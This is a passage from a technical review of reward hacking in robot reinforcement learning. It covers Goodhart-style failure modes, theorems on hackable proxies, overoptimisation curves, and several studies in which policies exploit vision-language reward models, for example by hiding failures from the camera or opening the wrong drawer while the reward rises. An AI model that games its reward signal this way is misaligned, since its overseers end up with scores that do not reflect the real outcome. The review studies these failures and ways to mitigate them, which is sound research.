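A classifier that is wrong on 1% of held-out images can be wrong on nearly every image produced by a policy trained on its reward. Suppose the 1% are all images of a gripper resting on the handle of a closed drawer, which the classifier accepts as a success, and the starting policy reaches this position ten times as often as it opens the drawer. Both earn the same reward, so early training mostly reinforces resting on the handle. If the trained policy spends 95% of its time there, the classifier is wrong on 95% of the images it receives, even though its weights haven't changed.

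*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey mainly about language models, gives the same explanation: reward models fail under strong optimisation because the policy moves to outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data.

Manheim and Garrabrant call this mechanism *extremal* and distinguish two versions. In one, the model learned too simple a relationship, which was close enough on ordinary data. In the other, the relationship changes. For example, the distance between a drawer's handle and the chest is a good measure of how far the drawer is open until the drawer comes off its runners. More data from ordinary attempts won't reveal that change.

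### A broken causal link

Suppose a progress model for washing dishes learns from videos that foam goes with clean plates, because scrubbing causes both. A policy trained on the model's score can produce foam by squeezing out more soap, which leaves the plate dirty. The robot then changes the signal without going through the cause it shares with the goal. This can happen even though the correlation in the videos was real and a foamy plate isn't an unusual image.

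Singh and colleagues' cloth task failed in this way because the arm could put its gripper in the right place without draping the cloth. More videos of good draping would not have helped, since the gripper is in the right place in all of them. The classifier needs examples where the gripper is in the right place but the cloth is not draped, and VICE gets some by using the policy's own attempts as negatives.

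### Search for errors

Manheim and Garrabrant use *adversarial* only for cases that involve a second agent with its own goals. In one version, that agent is rewarded for raising a measure and finds a cause of the measure that the designer had treated as fixed. The simulated hand that moved between the camera and the object fits this description, because the evaluators' judgement depended on a line of sight that nobody had realised the robot could change.

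An ordinary training algorithm has a similar effect. It tries thousands of variations and keeps what scores well, so it can find errors too rare for a random test to turn up. Skalse and colleagues illustrate how suddenly behaviour can change with Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that researchers had used for years. In 2021, improved optimisation produced a cartwheeling gait that scored so far above earlier policies that it broke the simulator.

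### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Skalse and colleagues call a proxy *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, that it ranks the wrong way round:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi').$$

If no such pair exists, raising the proxy can never lower the true reward. The paper illustrates this with a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean and gets a fixed reward for each clean one.

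| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy values | Hackable? | Wrongly ranked pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone scores above bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom score above kitchen alone |

Leaving the kitchen out of the reward is safe here, but leaving out the bedroom as well is not. Even leaving out only the kitchen becomes unsafe if the robot can clean rooms with some probability. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, earns 0.6 on both the proxy and the true reward. Cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom half the time earns 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse behaviour higher.

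Under the general theorem, a proxy is unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, and two such sums can agree on every comparison across a continuous range of policies only if they produce the same ranking. Skalse and colleagues show that considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't change this. For a finite list of policies, some imperfect but unhackable proxy always exists, but this is of little use in robotics because neural networks adjust their action probabilities continuously.

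The theorem covers finite numbers of states and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current state and action. Its definition of an unhackable proxy is also very strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A proxy for washing dishes counts as hackable if it gives a low score to a policy that solves climate change, though no dishwashing robot would ever come across that policy. Proving that a proxy is hackable therefore shows that optimising it could lead to a worse policy, but doesn't establish how likely this is during training.

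*Correlated Proxies* uses a test closer to practice, in which reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true reward than the policy it started from. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. The test can miss harm that the true reward doesn't count. For example, a policy whose success rate rises from 20% to 30% would pass even if it had also learned to damage the drawer in some of its failures.

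### Low average error, high regret

*Regret* is the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produced. Low prediction error doesn't guarantee low regret. Luo and colleagues credit this result to *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025). A short calculation shows how regret can be high even when prediction error is low.

Let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1, and let the learned reward differ from the true one by δ on average over the test data. Suppose neither the best policy nor the trained one visits any state more than *C* times as often as it appears in the test data. The learned reward then misjudges each policy by at most *C*δ per step. The trained policy scores at least as well as the best one on the learned reward, so

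$$\text{regret per step} \le 2C\delta.$$

With δ = 0.01 and policies that resemble the test data (*C* = 1), regret is at most 0.02. In the drawer example, the share of images with the gripper on the handle rose from 1% to 95%, so *C* is at least 95 and the bound is at least 1.9, which is too large to be useful when the reward can't exceed 1. If the policy reaches states absent from the test data, *C* is infinite. A better classifier lowers δ, but training the policy can increase *C* much faster.

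### Why the true reward rises and then falls

*Overoptimisation* is the stage of training when the proxy still rises but the true outcome falls. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains it geometrically. Each policy is a point, with one coordinate for how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies fill a shape with flat sides, and each reward is a direction in the same space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90°, the true reward rises at first. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it has to turn and move along that side, which may lower the true reward.

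The same thing happens with a household robot that has limited time. Suppose an hour of wiping surfaces is worth 1 and an hour of tidying is worth 0.5, but the proxy reverses these values. The robot is initially idle 40% of the time.

| Stage | Wiping | Tidying | Idle | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| No idle time left | 30% | 70% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
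| End of training | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.50 |

At first the robot tidies during its idle time, which helps both the proxy and the goal. Once it has no idle time left, it can raise the proxy further only by tidying instead of wiping, although wiping contributes more to the goal.

Karwowski and colleagues looked for this pattern in 30,400 simulated cases. The environments were small, such as grids and random networks of at most 512 states, and both the true and proxy rewards were artificial. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of cases. That figure depends on how they sampled the environments and rewards, so we can't use it to estimate how often this happens with real robots.

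Gao and colleagues had earlier measured the full curve for language models. To avoid paying for human judgements, they used a large reward model as the ground truth and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then optimised against the smaller models and tracked the larger one's score. They expressed the amount of optimisation through the *KL divergence*, which measures how much a policy's behaviour differs from that of the starting policy and is zero when the two are identical. With *d* as its square root, the true score followed

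$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Here α describes the early gain and β how quickly exploitation reduces it. For best-of-*n* selection, the true score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at *d* = α/β. Larger reward models had smaller values of β, and more training data also helped. A policy five times as large reached its peak at nearly the same KL divergence, so in this test a more capable policy didn't exploit the reward model any sooner.

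Pan and colleagues (2022) tested hand-written proxies in simulated control problems. Skalse and colleagues report that reward hacking occurred in 5 of those 9 settings. The true reward sometimes collapsed suddenly instead of declining smoothly. Luo and colleagues report that more capable agents exploited the flawed rewards more effectively, unlike the larger language models.

Robot policies have since shown some of these patterns. In one version of the drawer study, training could only choose among 24 fixed random inputs to an otherwise frozen policy. One of the two training algorithms settled on the inputs that Robometer scored highest, and task success fell in both runs. Khattar and colleagues found a similar fall in some tasks when a faulty verifier chose among more candidate movements. But a robot's true success may never rise in the first place. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026)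 describes a policy trained only on a VLM's reward for a task such as fitting a nut. The predicted reward climbed because of false positives, but the policy never completed the task, so stopping training early would not have helped.

### What limits on optimisation can guarantee

The simplest way to limit optimisation is to stop early. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this can be safe if the developer knows an upper limit θ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training should stop once the proxy's gain per unit of change in behaviour falls below sin θ times its maximum rate. In the household example, θ is 60°, so the threshold is 87% of the maximum. Filling idle time raises the proxy at the maximum rate, but replacing wiping with tidying raises it at only half that rate, so training stops when the replacement would begin, at a true value of 0.65.

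The rule prevented a fall in every case in the paper's simulations. It also gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the reward, depending on the environment, because it has to guard against every true reward within the angle θ. If the household proxy had been correct, the robot would have lost 0.15 with no benefit by stopping at 0.85. If the developer sets θ too low, the guarantee no longer holds. Estimating the angle for a robot with cameras would require some independent measurement of the true reward, which the proxy was meant to replace.

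A *KL penalty* discourages the policy from moving far from its starting behaviour. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0),$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy and β is now the strength of the penalty. The penalty can't tell good changes from bad ones. Turning an outcome that occurs in a share *p* of attempts into one that occurs every time requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/*p*), which is 3.0 for *p* = 5%. A robot that starts with a 5% success rate therefore needs at least that much to become reliable, and a false positive that occurs in 5% of attempts can take over at the same price. If β is 0.1, the penalty is 0.3 and both are worthwhile for a reward close to 1. If β is 0.5, the penalty is 1.5 and the policy can't fully adopt either.

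Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had the same effect on the true score as stopping early, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. In the drawer study, wrong-object failures increased with KL divergence at every checkpoint, so gentler optimisation only delayed them. Majka and El-Mhamdi also cite a proof that when a proxy can take extreme values often enough, some policy has an arbitrarily high proxy reward, a small KL penalty and a low true reward. A success probability can't exceed 1, which rules out this failure, but a distance from a faulty depth camera has no upper limit.

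*Pessimistic ensembles* train several reward models and use the lowest score, or subtract a penalty when the models disagree. Luo and colleagues cite Coste and colleagues (2024) on this approach. If five classifiers each accept 10% of failures and their errors are independent, all five accept only 0.001% of failures. But independence is hard to get. If five networks are trained on the same photographs, and none shows a gripper on the handle of a closed drawer, all five may accept that image. The ensemble also rejects more real successes. If each classifier independently accepts 95% of them, all five accept only 77%.

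Replacing the reward model during training removes errors after the policy has started to exploit them. Under Gao and colleagues' simplifying assumptions, splitting a training run into *k* rounds, with fresh human judgements for each, raises the final true score by β*d* log *k*. Replacing the model does not correct for ordinary selection on noise, and each round takes more human time.

### The case for optimising an imperfect proxy

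None of these results implies that developers should avoid imperfect rewards. In the noise calculation, a signal with as much error as information still gives 71% of the improvement of a perfect one. In about four fifths of Karwowski and colleagues' cases, the true reward did not rise and then fall. Skalse and colleagues proved the most pessimistic of these results, but they wrote in 2022 that developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice with some care.

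Robots have learned a lot from flawed rewards, as in Robometer's bowl task. Luo and colleagues set out to find Robometer's failures, and also used it to train policies on a stacking task. In two of three arrangements of the cubes, success rose to 88% and 84%, and the robot stopped stacking the wrong cube. In the third, it stacked the wrong cube far more often than before.

The strongest objection to caution is that it also produces robots that fail. A policy that stays close to a 5% success rate is safe from overoptimisation but useless for the task. Karwowski and colleagues recommend their stopping rule mainly for cases where avoiding a fall in true reward is essential, since ordinary optimisation often achieves a higher true reward in the end. A laundry-folding robot can exploit its reward for a while without much harm if someone inspects the shirts before the robot goes into service. The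 same behaviour is dangerous in a robot that learns by handing people knives, because it could injure someone during training.

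## What do policies learn when they exploit a vision-language reward?

Policies mostly learn to produce camera views that the reward model wrongly scores as success. A robot may hold its gripper beside an object without grasping it, line up a part without inserting it, or move so that its gripper hides the failure from the camera. Training can't distinguish these views from real successes when the model's score is the only feedback. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) studied that situation on 40 tasks.

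### Learning 40 tasks from a score alone

SOLE-R1 is a VLM with 8 billion parameters. At each step it receives the instruction, the first frame of the attempt, the most recent frames and its own previous score. It writes a short account of what has changed, then outputs a progress score from −100 to 100. The researchers clip and rescale this score to get the reward.

The reward at each step is based on current progress rather than the change in progress. If success ends the attempt, a policy can therefore get more reward by waiting than by finishing, but here the training system had no success signal that could end it. On the real arm, each attempt lasted 20 steps, so a robot that finished early kept receiving the top score.

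The policies started from random movements, with no demonstrations and no tuning for the task. The tasks included opening drawers, pressing buttons and picking up cans. Most came from four simulators, and the rest used a real tabletop arm. The researchers measured true success from the simulator's state or, on the real arm, by physical criteria such as whether the drawer had closed to within about a centimetre. The policies never received this information.

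With SOLE-R1 as the reward, policies succeeded in at least half of their test attempts on 24 tasks, compared with 7 tasks for GPT-5 and 5 for Gemini. Policies rewarded by models that output a score without written reasoning, including Robometer and RoboReward, had success rates near zero almost everywhere except Meta-World, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. There, policies using three of these models exceeded 40% success on four tasks.

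The researchers were testing their own model. They trained three policies per task in simulation but only one per task on the real arm, typically with ten attempts per evaluation, so the real-robot results are weak evidence on their own. They also counted an attempt as successful if it met the criterion at any moment, so a robot that lifted a can and immediately dropped it was counted as succeeding at "pick up the can".

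The models also received different images. SOLE-R1 had external and wrist views, while GPT-5 and Gemini had only the external view. Schroeder and colleagues chose this setup after trying several on ten simple tasks, where adding the wrist view made the general-purpose models worse, so it probably didn't put those models at a disadvantage. GPT-5 and Gemini are also older models. Newer ones grade recorded attempts more accurately, but that doesn't show how accurate their scores would remain during training.

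### High scores with low success

A policy can fail because it has learned to get reward without doing the task, or because the reward provided no useful learning signal. To distinguish these cases, Schroeder and colleagues plotted two quantities for each task. *Perceived success* is the reward model's highest progress estimate during an attempt, averaged over attempts. *True success* is the highest true reward during an attempt, averaged in the same way.

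| | Low true success | High true success |
|---|---|---|
| **High perceived success** | Reward hacking | The task is learned and recognised |
| **Low perceived success** | Signal too weak to learn from | The task is learned but underrated |

When GPT-5 and the Gemini models provided the reward, most failures were reward hacking, in which policies reliably earned high scores while true success stayed near zero. The prompt for the Gemini models already included an instruction to estimate conservatively when in doubt, but this was not enough to prevent the hacking.

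SOLE-R1's failures mostly involved a weak reward signal. The robot hovered near an object, repeatedly tapped a handle, or regrasped it without moving it, and the score stayed low. In many of these tasks, the score also correlated poorly with the true reward, so the policy got little reward for small improvements. These failures are less deceptive because someone who looks only at the score can tell that the robot hasn't learned the task.

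Perceived success uses the highest score in each attempt, so one mistaken frame can make it high. The plot therefore shows whether a policy triggered false scores, but not how long they lasted.

### Four errors behind the scores

Schroeder and colleagues also reviewed 100 rollouts by hand and assigned each failure to one main error. They don't report how many rollouts came from each reward model, so small differences between the columns mean little.

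| Main error | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports success that the images contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% | 35% |
| Misses a brief contact or change | 34% | 14% | 17% | 19% |
| Can't tell the object's state from the view | 29% | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| Takes closeness or alignment for progress | 15% | 18% | 20% | 21% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% | 10% |

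*Success declared too early* is the easiest error to exploit, because it gives the full reward for part of the task. The general-purpose models sometimes mistook an object hidden by the gripper for a lifted one, or a gripper near an object for a grasp, and policies learned to produce those views. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* reports a similar mistake with a smaller VLM, which reported success in pick-and-place tasks while the robot was still picking the object up. On a real robot, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave full marks in Lee and colleagues' monkey task while the toy was still in the gripper.

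*Missing a brief event* usually has the opposite effect. If a latch releases or a finger first touches a button between two of the moments the model scores, or while the wrist camera is blocked, the score stays flat and the policy gets no credit for the progress. The same error could presumably help a policy if the missed event were a setback, such as an object slipping out of the gripper, but the review doesn't report such cases.

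*Hidden or ambiguous states* can make the score too low or too high. A single camera view may not show whether a part is fully inserted or whether the fingers have closed on the can. SOLE-R1 tends to give low scores in these cases, which makes it harder to exploit but also gives too little reward for the near misses that a policy needs to learn from early in training. A model that gives high scores when the view is unclear rewards the policy for obscuring it, for instance by keeping the gripper between the camera and the object.

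*Closeness or alignment mistaken for completion* affected all four models at similar rates, but they differed in how high the score rose. SOLE-R1 usually gave only a moderate score when the gripper was near a handle, so a policy could still earn more by pulling the handle. Even a moderate score can delay learning, though, if random exploration reaches that pose easily but rarely leads to a pull.

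### Why expert videos make a reward easier to exploit

SOLE-R1's training data include many deliberately generated failures. In a simulator, the researchers replayed expert demonstrations and inserted random actions partway through. Some of these attempts ended there, while others recovered. The researchers calculated progress from the simulator's exact distances between the gripper, the object and the goal. They spread the failures evenly over the stages of a task, so that the data included robots that never reached the object and robots that dropped it just before the end. Real videos lacked these measurements, so for those the researchers used reversed stretches of expert video.

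They then trained another version without the random-action failures, keeping the expert videos and the reversals, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Reward hacking increased substantially. Policies raised their scores by hovering near the target, lining objects up, or hiding the failure from the camera. Reversed videos of successes can't show failures such as a gripper closing beside the handle and grasping nothing.

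Two other changes had different effects:

- Without general training in spatial relations and in comparing images, the reward model was again easier to exploit, and more sensitive to the camera angle and the look of the scene.
- Without written reasoning, the scores became flatter and noisier. More policies failed because they had too little to learn from, not because they found false rewards.

These comparisons used the same base model and computing budget, so they are fairly strong evidence that realistic failures in the training data reduce exploitation. They don't show that the remaining errors are harmless, and the researchers warn that policies can still exploit SOLE-R1 in unfamiliar situations.

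### A reward that rose while success never came

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* examines one case of exploitation and tries to repair it without retraining the reward model. A simulated arm in Meta-World had to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL judged whether the arm had succeeded and output 1 or 0, which the policy received as its reward at every step. Over five training runs, the policy collected steadily more reward but never put the nut on the peg.

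The VLM's error rates on recorded demonstrations help explain this. It accepted 5.3% of the clips in which the task was unfinished, but only 0.6% of those in which the nut was on the peg. An unfinished clip was therefore almost nine times as likely to earn a reward as a finished one, so a policy that learned to finish the task would have received less reward.

The example also makes exploitation easier than usual, because asking the VLM for a verdict at every step gives it many chances to be wrong in one attempt. The researchers did this only to show the effect clearly. In their other experiments, the VLM gave a single verdict at the end.

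### Rewriting the instruction

Their remedy, Demo2Reward, changes only the text that the VLM receives. It uses 3 to 10 demonstrations in which a person has marked the moment of success, and it runs before the policy starts training:

1. The software cuts each demonstration into clips that start at the beginning and end at every successive step. Clips that end before the marked moment count as failures.
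2. The VLM judges these clips with the current instruction.
3. A second VLM receives the instruction, the error rates, a labelled demonstration and some misjudged clips, and writes a new instruction.
4. The software keeps the new instruction if it scores better, and repeats the process 100 times.

The score for an instruction *p* is

$$\hat{O}(p) = \text{TNR}(p) + 0.01 \times \text{TPR}(p),$$

where TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the VLM rejects and TPR is the share of finished clips that it accepts. One percentage point of false positives costs as much as missing every success. An instruction that recognises all successes but accepts 2% of unfinished clips scores 0.99, while one that rejects everything scores 1.00. The search can get stuck on an instruction of the second kind, which would give the policy no reward at all. The researchers therefore run it ten times from different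 starting points and keep the best result.

The table shows how the new instructions changed the VLM's verdicts on the demonstrations.

| Task | Unfinished clips accepted, before → after | Finished clips accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Move a can | 26.1% → 0% | 100% → 68.8% |
| Put a nut on a peg (Meta-World) | 5.3% → 0% | 0.6% → 14.9% |
| Pull a box with a stick | 0% → 0% | 0% → 41.3% |
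| Fit a square nut | 1.4% → 0% | 33.3% → 6.7% |

If the error rates for the can also applied to whole attempts, a robot that succeeds in 5% of attempts would get about five-sixths of its rewards for failed attempts under the original instruction. Under the new instruction, it would get no rewards for failed attempts but would miss the reward for almost a third of its successes.

The zeros need some caution because the search chose each instruction for doing well on these same clips, which come from only three demonstrations per task. The clips also show an expert who hasn't finished yet, not a policy that has gone wrong. The training results are better evidence.

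### What the policies learned with the new instruction

The Demo2Reward experiments started with policies already trained on demonstrations, which makes the task easier than SOLE-R1's random start. On four Meta-World tasks, with ten runs each, policies trained on the true reward peaked at about 60% to 80% success. Most VLM-based rewards, including RoboReward, produced little or no success. Demo2Reward outperformed all of them, raising success by up to 40%, and came close to the true reward on the task of pushing a mug under a coffee machine.

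The repair also improved learning on the can and square-nut tasks, even though the new square-nut instruction made the VLM miss more successes than before. This fits the idea that a policy can learn from rare but trustworthy rewards. With another learning algorithm, the repair matched or beat the original instruction on the two tasks shown.

Some of the new instructions are odd. For the coffee task, the VLM must look for a small green dot near the machine's spout, probably a goal marker drawn by the simulator. Another instruction describes a blue stick as red. Two alternative instructions for closing a box add an unrequested requirement that the robot have lifted the box off the table. Policies trained with these two alternatives still did about as well as those trained with the main version.

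Each of these instructions is a proxy fitted to a few videos. It may work because lifted boxes and green dots happen to go with success in those videos. The researchers acknowledge that an instruction could overfit if the visual conditions change between the demonstrations and training. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) also reports that VLMs can give contradictory rewards for the same attempt when the instruction is paraphrased.

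Demo2Reward was also tested on a real arm that had to put a lid on a pot, using ten demonstrations for the search. After about 100 attempts, policies trained with Demo2Reward had a success rate 20% higher than those trained with the original instruction, which hindered learning by producing frequent false positives. They did about as well as policies trained on the "true" reward. These results are averages over three runs.

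The true reward in this test is also a proxy. It measures the position of the gripper, which already holds the lid at the start, and counts any position within 2.5 cm of the target horizontally and 3.5 cm vertically as success. If the target is the position of a properly seated lid, a lid held 3 cm above the pot would count. The result shows that the VLM's verdicts trained the robot about as well as this position rule did, but it is less certain how often the pot ended up properly closed.

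### Training inside a learned video simulator

Attempts on a real robot are slow, and failures can damage it. Some researchers therefore train a *world model*, a neural network that generates the images that should follow from recent camera images and the robot's proposed actions. The policy practises on the generated video, and a reward model scores the result.

A policy trained in a world model and scored by a reward model can exploit errors in both. Suppose the gripper closes next to a cup, and the world model generates frames in which the cup rises with it. The reward model would be correct to classify those frames as a success, but a real gripper would not have lifted the cup. *WoVR* (2026) calls the result optimisation on "hallucinated success".

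A better reward model can't correct this. Let *a* be the share of failures that the world model turns into apparent successes. If the reward model accepts a share *t* of apparent successes and a share *f* of apparent failures, the share of failures that earn a reward is

$$a\,t + (1-a)\,f.$$

With *a* = 5%, *t* = 95% and *f* = 2%, this comes to about 6.7%. With a perfect reward model, it is still 5%. Training can then raise *a*, since actions that cause errors in the world model earn more reward and become more common.

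The errors also build up, because the policy chooses its next action from generated frames and the world model generates the next frames from its own earlier output. According to the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a fixed simulator fails most often in the states that a changed policy visits.

One answer is to keep updating the world model. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) feeds the improved policy's rollouts back into it. Its examples include generated videos in which wrong actions correctly lead to visible failure, though a few chosen videos can't show how often the model gets this wrong. *WoVR* also periodically realigns the world model with the policy, and it starts imagined attempts from selected frames so that errors accumulate over fewer steps.

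### Lowering the reward for unreliable frames

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HaWMPO*, left the world model fixed and tried to estimate when its output was unreliable. The policy, a VLA called OpenVLA-OFT, had learned from one demonstration per task. It proposes eight actions, the world model generates eight frames, and the cycle continues from there. A reward model scores the frames, and a separate *hallucination model* outputs a number *H* from 0 (reliable) to 1 (unreliable). The policy then receives

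$$\hat{R} = (1 - \alpha H)\,R,$$

where *R* is the original reward and α sets the strength of the penalty.

To train the hallucination model, the researchers replayed recorded actions in the world model and compared the generated frames with the real ones. They combined measures of visual similarity, depth, motion and image quality into one score, with equal weight. During policy training, there are no real frames for comparison, so the hallucination model predicts this score from the generated frames and the actions.

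In a test on 50 clips, 18 of which people had judged to be hallucinated, the hallucination model gave a hallucinated clip a higher *H* than a faithful one in 94% of possible pairs. Image quality alone ranked only 31% of pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Clips with sharp, attractive frames were, if anything, more likely to be hallucinated, so a reward for realistic-looking video would have tended to favor the wrong clips. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the hallucination model's training target, which is a little strange given this result.

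The table gives success rates on three groups of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The starting policy had no training in the world model, while the other two had 200 training steps there. All three were tested in the ordinary simulator.

| Training | Spatial | Goal | Object | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 61.5% | 48.2% | 36.3% | 48.7% |
| World model, no penalty | 69.2% | 64.0% | 49.6% | 60.9% |
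| World model with penalty | 77.2% | 61.6% | 52.2% | 63.7% |

Most of the improvement came without the penalty for hallucinated frames. Adding the penalty raised success by 2.8 points on average but slightly lowered it on the Goal tasks. The Object tasks may show slight overoptimisation. Without the penalty, success on them reached 54.2% after 120 steps and fell to 49.6% after 200, while with it success stayed between 52% and 53%. A drop of that size could also be noise.

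The penalty in these runs was mild. With α = 0.3, a completely hallucinated success still earns 70% of the full reward, much more than a failure earns, so a policy that can't yet do the task would still gain from hallucinated successes. Setting α to 1 removes that reward. This raised success on the Goal tasks to 66.2%, but α = 0.3 worked better on the other two groups. The researchers could compare these settings only because the ordinary simulator measured true success.

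They also tried the policies on a real G1 humanoid robot, which had to put a tissue in a box and headphones on a stand. The starting policy succeeded in 27 of 40 attempts, the policy trained without the penalty in 29, and the one trained with it in 32. Chance could easily produce differences of this size, and Chen, Liu and colleagues call the evidence preliminary. The results at least suggest that practising on generated video didn't make the robot worse.

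### When the video generator itself is trained on a score

A world model can also be trained by reinforcement learning, with the video generator as the policy and each video as a rollout. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, used two general-purpose video scores as rewards for training such generators. The scores moved within a narrow range and the videos barely improved. The researchers found four recurring faults among the highly scored videos: blur, shadow or an obstruction hid physical mistakes; the robot hardly moved; the background had lost its detail; or the video superficially matched the instruction but objects broke the laws of physics.

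No robot was learning in these experiments. The faults would still matter if the generator were later used as a simulator, because a video that hides the moment of contact doesn't show whether the robot grasped anything.

Li and colleagues replaced the scores with a longer procedure built around a VLM. It first describes the video without having the instruction, which lowers the risk of reporting the requested action just because someone requested it. Separately, it turns the instruction into a fixed list of requirements. It then compares the two, returns to doubtful frames, and checks them against software that tracks the motion of points in the image. The reward combines fixed marks for the task (*T*), physical plausibility (*P*) and visual quality (*V*):

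$$R = (0.70\,T + 0.20\,P + 0.10\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P).$$

On its own, this formula gives a failed task (*T* = 0) a reward of 0.30 if the video is physically plausible and clear. The researchers therefore added a rule that sets the reward to zero when the evidence shows failure or when the video doesn't show enough to decide.

Without the failure rule, the procedure gave a positive reward to many of the 60 clips that showed failures or didn't reveal the outcome: 48 with one VLM and 51 with another. With the rule, those numbers fell to 0 and 3. Among 20 other clips that showed real progress, it wrongly gave zero reward to one with the second VLM and made no such errors with the first. The procedure could often detect a failure, so much of the problem was apparently in the formula, which still gave a positive reward.

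The two standard scores gave positive rewards to all 60 clips, but one of them uses a scale that starts at 1, so its rewards are always positive. For training, it matters more whether a failed clip scores above a successful one. The comparison is also limited because software had labeled the clips and the researchers had used the same clips to develop their procedure. Training on the new reward improved the accuracy of three video generators on a robotics benchmark by between 0.8 and 3.1 points.

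### Flawed rewards that still helped

In several of these experiments, a policy optimised a flawed reward and got better at the task. SOLE-R1's policies improved this way on 24 tasks, and OpenVLA-OFT did in the world model without the hallucination penalty.

*Goal-Driven Reward by Video Diffusion Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method that generates a video of the task and rewards the policy for behaving like it. One experiment deliberately used flawed videos in which objects jumped from one place to another. On a pick-and-place task, the policy scored 574 with these videos and 796 with clean ones, compared with 454 for a baseline with an ordinary dense reward. The flaws therefore removed about two thirds of the method's benefit over the baseline.

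Policies could have exploited errors in these rewards, but useful behaviour earned enough reward that they learned it instead within the training time. In the nut task, the VLM almost never rewarded completion. SOLE-R1's policies had no demonstrations to start from, but they often learned the task because the score usually kept rising as they came closer to completing it.

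## Can task success rise while the robot learns the wrong behaviour?

Task success can rise while the robot learns the wrong behaviour, because training can turn some failures into successes and others into mistakes that look like success. In *CriticHack*, Luo and colleagues trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a chest, using Robometer's scores as the reward. Success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-object failures, in which the robot opened the upper drawer instead, rose by 10.9 points. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen the improvement and missed the increase in wrong-object failures.

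### How the experiment worked

The robot used a *diffusion policy*, which starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a short sequence of movements. It had learned from demonstrations and had never trained on a learned reward. The robot succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The upper drawer was already partly open at the start of each attempt, which probably made this mistake easier.

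Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned the policy with reinforcement learning while keeping Robometer fixed. The only reward was Robometer's estimated probability of success at the end of each attempt. Control runs instead used a reward from the simulator, which was the middle drawer's final opening divided by 54 mm and capped at 1. Both groups used the same starting policy, algorithm and number of attempts, so a consistent difference between them must come from the reward.

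The researchers determined every outcome from positions stored in the simulator, which Robometer never received. They could therefore count wrong-object failures separately, regardless of Robometer's scores.

### Both outcomes rose together

The table shows how much each outcome changed, in percentage points, averaged over the training runs.

| Reward used in training | Runs | Success | Wrong-object failures |
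|---|---|---|---|
| Robometer's success probability | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer's published recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement (control) | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

Chance could explain the small rise in the control runs. Luo and colleagues later repeated the Robometer and control training with three more runs each. Wrong-object failures rose more in each of the eight Robometer runs than in any of the eight control runs.

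The published recipe, which comes from the bowl task, penalises every step and uses a success threshold of 0.6. In a separate set of drawer attempts, that threshold accepted 89% of wrong-object failures and 73% of real successes. The recipe would therefore have been more likely to stop the robot and record a success when it opened the wrong drawer than when it opened the right one.

Training on Robometer made the robot better at opening drawers but no better at choosing one. Among attempts that ended in either a success or a wrong-object failure, 55% were successes before training. After training, the share was 52% with Robometer and 66% in the control runs. Attempts in which the robot opened both drawers count as successes, so the wrong-object count leaves them out. The share of all attempts in which the robot opened the upper drawer rose by 15.7 points with Robometer and 5.0 points in the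 control runs.

The robot failed less often overall, but how much its new failures matter depends on the task. Opening the wrong drawer may be no worse than waving the arm in the air, but choosing the wrong medicine bottle would be much worse. A success rate doesn't show which kind of failure has replaced the old ones.

A second starting policy, tested with a different drawer layout, showed a similar but smaller effect. Success rose by 8.4 points and wrong-object failures by 3.8. This policy is a less clean test because it had already trained on scores from both reward models. However, the researchers compared its attempts before and after training from identical starting conditions. Most new wrong-object failures replaced other kinds of failure, not successes. Out of 2,560 pairs, 189 changed from another failure to a wrong-object failure, and only 45 changed from a success to a wrong-object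 failure. Another 302 changed from another failure to a success, and 50 changed from a wrong-object failure to a success.

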